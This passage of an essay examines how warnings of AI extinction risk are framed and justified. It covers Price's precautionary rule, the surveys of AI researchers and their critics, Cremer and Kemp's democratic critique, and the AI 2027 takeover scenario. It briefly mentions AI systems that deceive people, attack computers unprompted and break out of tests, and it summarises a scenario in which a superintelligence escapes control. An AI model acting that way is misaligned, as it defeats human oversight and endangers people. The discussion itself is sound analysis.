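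That answer is a large concession, because most people would call a catastrophe with a small, unknown weight a risk, and they can discuss a risk without mentioning fate. Few of the warnings of 2026 took Dupuy's form anyway. Coxon wrote "could", and Hubinger gave a probability. Yudkowsky came closer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, but even that title is conditional. A campaigner who dropped the condition would be telling people that a catastrophe will happen while working to prevent it.

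### Big bang, low bar

In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), the philosopher Huw Price defends warnings with a rule that safety engineers already follow: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can stop watching for it. He complains that public debate ignores this rule. He thinks people forget it because it lacks a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and he offers his title as one.

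His historical case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A freezing night had damaged the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Six months earlier Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the supplier Thiokol, had warned managers in a memo that the seals could cause a catastrophe and cost lives. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but NASA officials were scornful, and one asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers. NASA's management said it was aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, found that NASA's own engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135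 missions, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

Price's other case is AI, and he wrote partly in answer to the *Nature* editorial that had asked people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He objects that the journal dismissed the concerns of leading scientists, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, as "fearmongering narratives" without having comparable expertise on the other side. He doesn't claim that the doomsday is coming. Emergency room doctors, he points out, treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real one is worse, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent one is worse. Price thinks the risk of extinction should be treated like a possible heart attack, so people who want to set the worry aside have to prove more than those who raise it.

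Price acknowledges that the comparison with *Challenger* fails in places. Boisjoly's team had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody in 2024 had built the kind of AI that Price's experts feared. NASA also had people whose job was to listen to the engineers. AI had no such institution, so Price concludes that journals and academies had to bear some of the responsibility. The UK AI Security Institute and a few other bodies now partly fill this gap by testing new models, but none has the power to stop a release.

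Price says less about another difference, which is that Boisjoly warned managers who could stop the flight, while Coxon warned strangers on X, most of whom have no power to intervene. The rule shows that someone should investigate a danger, but advocates need a separate argument that alarming the public is a good way to get it investigated. They have one, since the managers in the AI case have heard the warning many times and carried on.

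#### The rule with numbers

The rule is p × L > c, where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss if it happens, and c is the cost of paying attention to it. All the prices below are invented.

Suppose NASA values a shuttle and its crew at $3 billion and a delay costs $1 million. If the risk of losing them is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss from flying is $30,000 and the launch looks sensible. If the risk is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $30 million and NASA should wait for warmer weather. Management and engineers could both have accepted Price's rule and still disagreed about whether to launch that morning.

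If a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million and leaves out future generations, extinction would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. A $100 million inquiry that could remove the whole danger would be worth its price at any probability above 1 in 80 million. More realistically, if the inquiry removed a hundredth of the danger, the threshold would be 1 in 800,000. A pause in AI development that cost $1 trillion and removed a tenth of the danger would need a probability above 1 in 800. The shuttle case depended on whether the probability was closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The inquiry would be worth its price at either probability, but the pause would be worth it only at 1 in 100.

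A low threshold also lets in many baseless warnings, because nobody can prove that an imagined disaster has a probability below 1 in 800,000. Yudkowsky named the extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In Bostrom's later version, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

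Price calls this a reasonable point but replies that people should rely on experts to tell them which disasters to take seriously, and that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". His evidence for the second claim is Bensinger (2021), *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of 44 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. This is poor evidence, because people don't usually choose that career unless they already think the risk is substantial. A commenter on the results noted that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower numbers on somewhat similar questions.

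The objection also shows that c is more than the price of an inquiry. Investigating a thousand imagined disasters at $100 million each would cost $100 billion and occupy most of the people qualified to do it. A government would have to rank the disasters, which requires some idea of how probable each one is. Hansson's demand for positive grounds, which the loaded pistol met and polywater did not, would remove most of the list before anyone did any calculations. Price's rule works best after this screening, as a reason not to demand much more evidence once there is some.

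### What a number can mean

Pinker doubts that a probability of human extinction means anything, because extinction can happen only once and so can't be counted over many trials, as a casino can count how often the ball lands on red. In his view, a probability given for a one-time event reflects only how confident the person giving it feels.

People sensibly assign probabilities to many events that happen only once, such as a particular election. A forecaster might give a candidate a 10 percent chance of winning. Researchers can check such a forecaster by collecting all the events to which she gave 10 percent and seeing whether about one in ten happened. Some people do well on this test year after year, so their stated confidence is evidence of how likely an event is.

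The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept this for elections but not for extinction. In a 2024 essay they called estimates of extinction risk from AI too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer gets a probability by counting past cases, but there are no past cases of machines wiping out a species. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they regard as a feeling with a number attached. They also think a government that restricts what its citizens may do owes them reasons they could accept, and they don't count a hunch as such a reason.

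A forecaster's good record on other questions is weaker evidence than it seems that she can judge very unlikely events, because the usual scoring methods barely penalize mistakes about them. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1 percent. When the event fails to happen, as it nearly always will, her penalty is only 0.0001 on a scale that runs to 1, so she still looks like an excellent forecaster despite exaggerating the danger a hundredfold.

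Price answers that the shuttle's engineers had no large trials behind their estimate either, and that anyone who has to choose must work with rough judgements. He is right that the difference is one of degree, but it is a large difference, because the engineers could inspect seals from earlier flights and later missions tested their estimate.

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, makes a stronger reply in the project's *FAQ* on its surveys. A government that lets AI development go ahead is also relying on a guess about the danger, usually one that nobody has written down. To avoid relying on such a guess, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do some good whether the risk is large or negligible. That works for cheap measures such as better computer security. But a government can't tell whether an expensive measure, such as a long pause, is worth the money without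 some view of how likely the disaster is, and rejecting the pause also implies such a view.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own later work shows how hard it is to do without an estimate of how likely superintelligence is. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) proposes thinking of AI as something like electricity or the internet, rather than as a potential superintelligence. Nobody would base policy on that view without thinking superintelligence fairly unlikely, or at least a long way off.

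People with the best forecasting records haven't settled the matter. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters, who have outstanding records on political events, gave a median 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 percent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, later compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This is only a weak reason to take less comfort from the 0.38 percent, because people can misjudge how fast a technology will improve and still be right about whether it will cause extinction.

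### Asking the researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences four times since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the most recent round, from 2024, as finding advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Grace describes the method in most detail for the 2023 round and says the other rounds were very similar. For that round, her team wrote individually to every author they could reach from five conferences and a journal, about 20,000 people. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk. The team paid respondents and sent repeated reminders, and 2,778 people, or about 15 percent, responded.

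Respondents gave a probability that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each saw one of three wordings, picked at random. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the medians for 2023 were:

- 5 percent when the question named future AI advances as the cause and set no date
- 5 percent when it added a limit of 100 years
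- 10 percent when it named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause

These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could ruin humanity and can't be more likely than all of them combined. Different people saw each wording, so no respondent contradicted himself, but a group with firm views would not have given the narrower danger twice the probability. Grace says that experts' predictions are often inconsistent and that nobody should treat these answers as reliable forecasts.

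Alexander's figure of over half giving at least a 10 percent chance comes from the 2024 round, in which 72 percent also wanted more priority for safety research. The "over half" figure may reflect little or no growth in alarm since 2023, when Grace and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the wording.

#### Who answers, and what they mean

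Critics have suspected that worried people were more willing to take part in the survey. Grace's best evidence against this is that the median in 2023 was also 5 percent among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Only about one respondent in ten called the subject a particular interest, so a small group of committed worriers can't have produced the result.

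If people who have hardly considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer probably owes little to expert knowledge. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Only 21 percent of the 111 experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Researchers who build AI systems know a lot about what those systems can do, but many have never studied the argument that the systems might act against people.

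Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the survey invited "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen. He is right that an answer with no mechanism behind it is hard to check. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider the risk a real concern. Even if every individual number is a guess, her results show that some researchers in the field are worried, which people used to deny.

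The phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is also a problem because it includes futures in which everyone is alive but humans no longer control anything. In this it comes close to Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability people gave. Headlines that present the result as the chance of human extinction therefore overstate what respondents said.

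Some psychologists worry that people say "5 percent" when they mean "hardly any chance at all". In one 2023 experiment, respondents read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. Grace doubts that this explains her results, because many researchers gave 10 percent or 50 percent, and somebody who means one in a million is unlikely to write either. She also notes that nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. Still, an effect that large is a reason to be cautious about treating a percentage given in a survey as a settled belief.

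#### Newer surveys

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers without asking them to estimate probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the 3,718 answers they gave to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. The team thinks that public debate, which a few powerful voices dominate, misrepresents the field.

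The 3 percent depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. The team put 4 percent under "alignment and control", 2 percent under "advanced AI", 1.6 percent under unspecified safety fears and 1 percent under "disempowerment". Some of those people may well have had an existential catastrophe in mind, but counting all of them would bring the total to no more than 12 percent.

Grace's respondents and O'Donovan's could both have told the truth. A researcher may think there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe someday and still worry most about fraud, because it is happening now. By Price's arithmetic, though, a 5 percent chance of losing everything should come first. So either most researchers don't weigh dangers by multiplying probability by loss, or they don't quite believe their own 5 percent, and neither survey can show which.

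The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. AI Impacts puts the response rate for O'Donovan's survey at 4 percent, while O'Donovan's team puts it at 7.6 percent. The higher figure counts the 7,595 researchers who started the survey, out of 99,516 invited, and the lower one counts only the 4,260 whose responses the team analysed. Even the higher rate is about half of Grace's. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment, and they acknowledge that people interested enough to answer are unlikely to be typical.

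*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much survey results can depend on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the organisers put a version of Grace's question to the audience. The median answer was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. The organisers had changed the wording slightly, and AI had improved since 2023, but the most likely explanation is that people who attend an event on AI and extinction are already worried about it.

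Both of the large surveys date from 2024, before AI models broke into real companies' systems or proved famous conjectures. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey about policy, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. People can hold that opinion for many reasons, including concerns about lost jobs and concentrated power, so the result can't be used as an updated estimate of the probability of extinction.

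### What the spread of answers allows

Individual estimates vary even more than the surveys do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects some of them second-hand. Yann LeCun gives less than 0.01 percent, Geoffrey Hinton 10 to 20 percent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy 99.9 percent. They were not all estimating the same outcome or the same period, but differences of definition can't explain a gap that wide, so at least one of them is badly wrong. One expert's estimate of 10 percent is therefore a poor guide to what other experts think. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave that figure as a minimum and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

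A reader should weight each estimate by how much she trusts it, rather than assume that the truth lies in the middle or that the estimates cancel out. Suppose she is 99 percent sure that LeCun's 0.01 percent is right and gives the remaining 1 percent of her trust to an estimate of 10 percent. Her own estimate should be about 0.11 percent, or 1 in 900, and nearly all of it comes from the estimate she thinks is probably wrong. For the same reason, a reader who trusts all of Grace's respondents equally should use their mean, which for the first wording in 2023 was 16 percent, well above the median of 5 percent. To consider the risk negligible, she would have to be almost certain that every worried expert is mistaken. This is the best support for Price's view that people who dismiss the danger carry the heavier burden of proof.

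By the same arithmetic, a cult leader who is certain of doomsday would raise everyone's estimate, unless listeners first asked what grounds he has. AI researchers have better grounds, since they can point to systems that already deceive people and attack computers without being asked. No survey can settle how far those grounds support a figure like 10 percent.

With the invented prices used earlier, 1 in 900 is far above the threshold for an inquiry and just below the threshold for a trillion-dollar pause. It would be enough to justify a pause that cost slightly less or removed a little more of the danger. Advocates of a pause would therefore do better to explain how it would work and what researchers would do with the time than to collect more estimates of the risk.

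## The case for taking the danger seriously and changing how it is described

Some people want governments to give the risk of extinction high priority but object to most of what the public hears about it, which they consider misleading, narrow or undemocratic. A description is misleading if it gives people a false idea of what the danger is or how likely it is. It is narrow if it leaves out other ways things could go wrong, or other remedies. It is undemocratic if a few people decide for everyone which futures are worth saving. These faults don't make the danger smaller, so someone can agree with Price about priorities and with Nordmann about how people drop the "if" from a claim.

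### The techno-utopian approach

The best statement of this position, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), came from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at the time, and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The paper calls the study of global catastrophes vital but argues that their colleagues' methods were not yet fit for it. Cremer and Kemp (2024) revised it as a book chapter with the same main argument.

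Their target is what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they find in the field's founding papers and most of its popular books. It combines three beliefs:

- Transhumanism is the view that people should explore becoming something more than human, for instance by living far longer or by running minds on computers.
- Total utilitarianism is the view that the best world contains the most well-being in total, no matter who has it or when they live.
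- Strong longtermism is the view that, in some situations at least, people ought to choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

Someone who accepts all three will think that nearly everything of value lies ahead, in the lives of an enormous number of happy posthumans. Failing to reach that future then counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2013 paper includes the failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition has the odd result of counting both a nuclear war that kills everyone soon and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major inventions as existential catastrophes. Many people who would be horrified by the war would be quite content with the long, sustainable future.

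Bostrom's numbers are just as strange. He concluded that if there is a 1 percent chance that 10^54 people could one day exist, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would do far more good than saving a billion lives. Counting that many possible people makes almost any sacrifice by the living look small.

#### Definitions

Later writers replaced "technological maturity" with vaguer language. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He wants humanity to make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell which risks threaten an undefined potential. They also ask how much of it has to be lost, and how permanently. They think Ord already has a particular potential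 in mind, since he counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe and writes admiringly about settling space.

This vagueness has misled the public in at least one case. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at 1 in 6, and journalists repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction. Cremer and Kemp accept that nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction, so their complaint is about the other outcomes the definition covers. It mostly doesn't apply to Coxon and Hubinger, who warned of people dying, but it does apply to the survey question that put extinction together with "severe disempowerment".

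#### Methods

Researchers who study climate change and natural disasters usually break a risk into the hazard itself, the people and things exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how everyone responds. For example, a medium-sized volcanic eruption can do enormous damage if it hits infrastructure that half the world depends on. Cremer and Kemp say that writers on existential risk look almost entirely at hazards and ask whether each one could kill everybody.

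They think that question favours the dangers people know least about. Climate data limit what anyone can claim about warming, but nobody has comparable data about a superintelligence. Nobody can therefore rule out an imagined way for it to kill everyone, and people can tell a more complete story about the imagined danger. A field that searches for a single hazard that would kill everyone, they write, "will end up writing science fiction". They would ask instead how much a given process adds to the overall chance of extinction, including by making other disasters worse.

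This is a good reason to distrust a ranking that depends on storytelling, but it doesn't show that AI ranks too high. When there is little data, the danger may be much smaller than people imagine, or it may be larger.

Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of assuming that any technology that can be built will be built. Its usual advice was to speed up protective inventions and slow down dangerous ones. They ask why steering the whole world's research so finely should be easier than a ban. Their example is weather weapons. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 treaty prohibited such attacks, and research seems to have dwindled. That is encouraging, but governments probably give up a weapon more readily when it was never very useful, and companies expect to make trillions from AI. The complaint is also dated, since by 2026 Yudkowsky, Alexander and a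 United States senator were all talking about bans.

#### Representation

Cremer and Kemp think it is reckless to let one unusual group decide which risks everybody else should run, though they acknowledge that such a group can still be right. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the main transhumanist association, 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The leading institutes are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires have paid for much of the work.

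Part of the recklessness is what Cremer and Kemp call response risk, the chance that the reaction to a threat itself causes harm. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led Americans to leave the decision to launch to one person, the president. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers controlled for the size and severity of the disaster. The causation may partly run the other way, because a government that is already failing has more reason to use such powers.

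They propose four changes:

- Researchers should study how likely extinction is separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society.
- They should state the moral and factual assumptions behind their estimates.
- They should borrow better methods from climate science and disaster research.
- The field should recruit people with different backgrounds and beliefs, and put its policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

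Cremer and Kemp consider the last of these the most important.

### What the field said back

Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (EA is effective altruism). The published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, and the pair had picked about half of them as likely sceptics. Cremer wrote that she and her co-author had lost friends and collaborators over it, and that some colleagues had tried to stop publication for fear of offending donors, though she didn't know whether that fear was justified.

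Several people who controlled such money replied under the post that it wasn't. One wrote that the criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" in his funding decisions, and the philosopher Will MacAskill offered to look for money for more such work. Public promises are easy to make, but later critics can hold donors to them. Researchers made a broader concession after a May 2023 workshop held by the two authors' institutes. Their *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* recognised that the field had not yet achieved the variety of methods and perspectives it needed.

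Other replies were less friendly. One commenter on Cremer's post thought the paper took on too much at once and asserted more than it argued. He also noted that it never discussed how future generations could take part in a democratic decision. This is a serious gap, because people who don't exist yet can't sit in a citizens' assembly, and the living might vote for a gamble whose risks fall mainly on their descendants. Jonas thought nobody had a right to make that kind of bet.

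The most useful reply accepts much of the criticism but still treats preventing catastrophe as a priority. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, agree that a longtermist argument goes too far for a democracy, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They argue that governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the interests of people alive now, already supports doing much more to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The calculations used earlier to illustrate Price's rule also left out future generations, and they still justified an inquiry at very low probabilities. If this is right, Cremer and Kemp have undermined an argument that the warnings don't need. Coxon's thread, for example, doesn't depend on readers accepting transhumanism.

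#### Whether voters would be careful

Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that democracy makes people safer. Democracies avoid famines and make war less likely, and citizens tend to be more cautious than their governments about matters such as using nuclear weapons. They also cite theoretical work in which a varied group of problem-solvers does better than a more uniform group whose members are individually more capable.

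In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons start from John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. Rawls thought such people would insist on equal political rights. Porter and Gibbons argue that these people would also care greatly about existential risk, and that it is doubtful whether democracy always minimizes it. If it doesn't, these people would have a reason to reject Rawls's guarantee of equal political rights.

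None of Cremer and Kemp's evidence concerns a kind of catastrophe that no voter has ever seen. The elected president of the United States has called the risks of AI a hoax. This suggests that an elected government might dismiss the advice of a citizens' assembly, though it is hardly a fair test of the assemblies themselves, whose members hear evidence before they decide.

The book *Calamity Theory* makes a similar demand from a different tradition. One chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, complains that Bostrom and his colleagues use the word "existential" without any interest in existentialism, the philosophy that starts from fragile, mortal life. They treat death as a problem for posthumans to solve. The chapter takes catastrophe seriously, but it looks for safety in mutual care, consent and "new forms of democracy and participation", which might include some kind of planetary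 government. It concedes that people still have to invent these forms.

### Agreeing on what to do

Other writers have tried to support the same conclusion by playing down the disagreement between people who worry about extinction and people who worry about present harms. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential catastrophe from AI. A decisive catastrophe happens suddenly, typically when a superintelligence escapes control. An accumulative one builds up from smaller damage, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, that weakens a society until a further shock makes it collapse permanently. If accumulative catastrophes are possible, a regulator who works on election deepfakes may be reducing existential risk without intending to.

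This is more accurate, because most warnings describe only the decisive kind. But it could also become an excuse to relabel social problems as existential risks, since almost any of them might contribute to a collapse one day. Hansson's objection to arguments from mere possibility applies here as much as it does to killer robots. Someone who calls biased hiring software an existential risk should explain how the damage adds up and why nobody could repair it.

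In 2021, the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made the more practical proposal that people with near-term and long-term worries about AI could support the same policies for different reasons. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that judges often agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the theory behind it. For example, one person might want outside audits because models leak private data, and another because models may learn to deceive. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) adds that there were never just two camps, and looks for common ground among many.

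#### A test of the idea

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists eleven points on which five people agree, though they disagree about nearly everything further in the future. Three of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had worked on *AI 2027* with Alexander. The other two, Narayanan and Kapoor, had written "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI to electricity. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who knew both groups, wrote the article's first draft.

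Much of the agreement depends on the definition of "strong AGI", which both sides use to mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, only faster and cheaper. They agree that until it exists, AI will behave like a normal technology and spread gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect strong AGI within ten years, but they concede that nothing about it would be normal if it arrived by then.

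They also agree on a fair amount of policy:

- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- AI should not have control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Independent auditors should test the most advanced models, and whistleblowers need better legal protection.
- Rapid self-improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

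The list doesn't include a pause, or any other measure that would be hard to justify if the danger turned out to be small. The two groups would have had to agree on how likely the danger is before they could agree on such a measure. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a "middle ground" between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find because, they think, it is difficult to understand one worldview while committed to another.

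Agreement between opponents isn't proof either. All five expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science by itself. Less than a year after they made this forecast, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the forecast was already wrong about mathematics. This error weakens the policies less than the forecast, because none of them depended on it.

#### Whether values are the problem

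There is now some evidence against Cremer and Kemp's suggestion that hidden values explain much of the disagreement in this debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They sorted each premise into one of five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and compared nearly all the possible pairs of one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of these pairs, compared with 37 percent for jobs and 26 percent for human relationships.

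The disagreement about extinction came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes. LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates are as far apart as any, both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about things like how fast AI abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. This suggests that most of the disagreement would remain even if moral views in the field were more varied.

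But guests on a technology podcast are the sort of group Cremer and Kemp had in mind. If they all share an assumption about progress, it won't show up as a disagreement. Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left more than two-fifths of their value premises unstated, probably because they seemed obvious, so the software had to infer them.

#### Amodei in January

Eight months before he called for a slowdown, Amodei tried to change the tone by himself with his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", published on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, Amodei warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks. By "doomerism" he means both quasi-religious thinking about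 AI and the belief that doom is inevitable. He considered disaster plausible but avoidable, and asked for safety research, transparency laws and export controls on chips.

The calm tone accompanied alarming claims. Amodei thought that AI better than humans at essentially everything might be two years away, and that it could seize power. By November he wanted the government to be able to block the training of a model. People can make drastic demands in moderate language, so a listener who judges warnings by their tone will misjudge many of them.

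### One sentence and one scenario

Comparing two warnings makes the complaints about framing easier to assess. One is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. The other is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) likened it to a "choose your own adventure" story because readers pick between two endings.

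| | The 2023 statement | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| How would it happen? | No account | AI takes over AI research, the United States and China race, and a superintelligence kills everyone with biological weapons |
| How likely is it, and on what basis? | No figure | No figure for the extinction ending, but separate forecasts of how fast AI will improve |
| When? | No date | Superhuman AI in 2027, extinction in mid-2030 |
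| What would count against it? | Nothing in particular | AI improving more slowly than the story describes |
| What should people do? | Make it "a global priority" | No recommendation, though the other ending involves a slowdown |

Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* contains almost no argument, but its publishers had a different aim. It explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the worst dangers, and that the one-sentence statement was meant to show them how many experts shared that concern. It did that well. It became a problem when people cited it as evidence of how large the danger is, because the statement compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war but doesn't estimate its size.

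*AI 2027* has the opposite fault of too much detail. The machine covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, quietly infects almost everyone, and then sets off the disease with a chemical spray. Each detail makes the story easier to picture, but it is also one more thing that has to come true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plot needs six steps, each 80 percent likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is then about 26 percent. If there is also a 50 percent chance that the machine would choose biological weapons, and a 10 percent chance that, having chosen them, it would use them in mid-2030, the chance of the whole story falls to about 1.3 percent.

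People tend to judge a detailed scenario more likely than a simpler one it includes. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to judge the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the break would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario couldn't happen without the break. The invasion made the break seem more likely by giving the forecasters a reason for it.

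The 1.3 percent chance of this one story doesn't show that extinction is unlikely, because extinction could happen in other ways, including ways nobody has written down. In the invented example, the 26 percent covers every version in which the six main steps occur, whatever weapon the machine chooses. A reader who finds the drones ridiculous or loses sleep over them has therefore learned very little about the danger. It would help if such scenarios marked which steps the argument needs and which are there for colour.

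#### The year in the title

The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for very advanced AI to arrive (their modal year), which is a weaker claim than it sounds. A forecaster might give 15 percent to 2027, 13 percent to 2028, 11 percent to 2029, and spread the rest thinly over later decades. Her modal year would be 2027, even though she thinks there is an 85 percent chance that very advanced AI won't arrive that year. Her median, the year by which she thinks the chance reaches one half, would be some time after 2029.

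When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By November 2025, Asterisk reported their medians as 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. All three still thought 2027 was plausible, but earlier than they expected. They revised their forecasts publicly, as forecasters should, but the scenario's title still included 2027.

In his November 2026 essay, Pinker reminded readers that 2027 was about six weeks away. He mentioned that the medians were "somewhat longer", but he placed the year next to Alexander's estimates of extinction, and a hurried reader could easily take it for the predicted date of doomsday. The passage he quotes from the scenario puts doomsday in mid-2030. Pinker might have been clearer, but anyone who puts a modal year on the cover should expect this kind of confusion.

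The scenario's detail is valuable because people can check it against events, which they could not do with the 2023 statement. The scenario's own follow-up compared its early predictions with what had happened and estimated that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted speed.

A short warning could answer all five questions. Someone might put the chance of AI killing most people by 2036 at 10 percent and say that this is a personal judgement, based on the fact that companies are building systems they can't reliably control. She might add that she would lower the figure if the next few generations of models stopped breaking out of tests, and that she wants outside inspectors with the power to halt training. This warning would be less memorable than "everyone dies" but much easier to argue with.

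### Whether softer words are honest

Yudkowsky and Soares would object that such advice suits people who put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent. They titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because they believe that will happen if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. In 2025 Soares urged others who are frightened to say so plainly and without embarrassment. He thinks that when an expert sounds embarrassed to talk about extinction, listeners conclude that the idea is silly.

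Zvi Mowshowitz made a related criticism of Amodei's essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought Amodei was trying to look like the reasonable man between two extremes when the situation isn't symmetrical, and was "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". If the people at one extreme are right, a writer in the middle is still wrong, only less so than the people at the other extreme.

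The objection is right that a person who expects everyone to die and talks only of "serious challenges" is hiding what her audience would most want to know. But she can often reframe her warning without concealing her belief, for example by leaving out the chemical spray, explaining what her confidence rests on, and saying what might still prevent the disaster. People who are less sure shouldn't misstate their beliefs either. Hubinger, whose estimate is a little over 10 percent, would mislead his listeners if he borrowed Yudkowsky's title. Experiments can show which wording persuades more people, but not whether it matches what the speaker believes.

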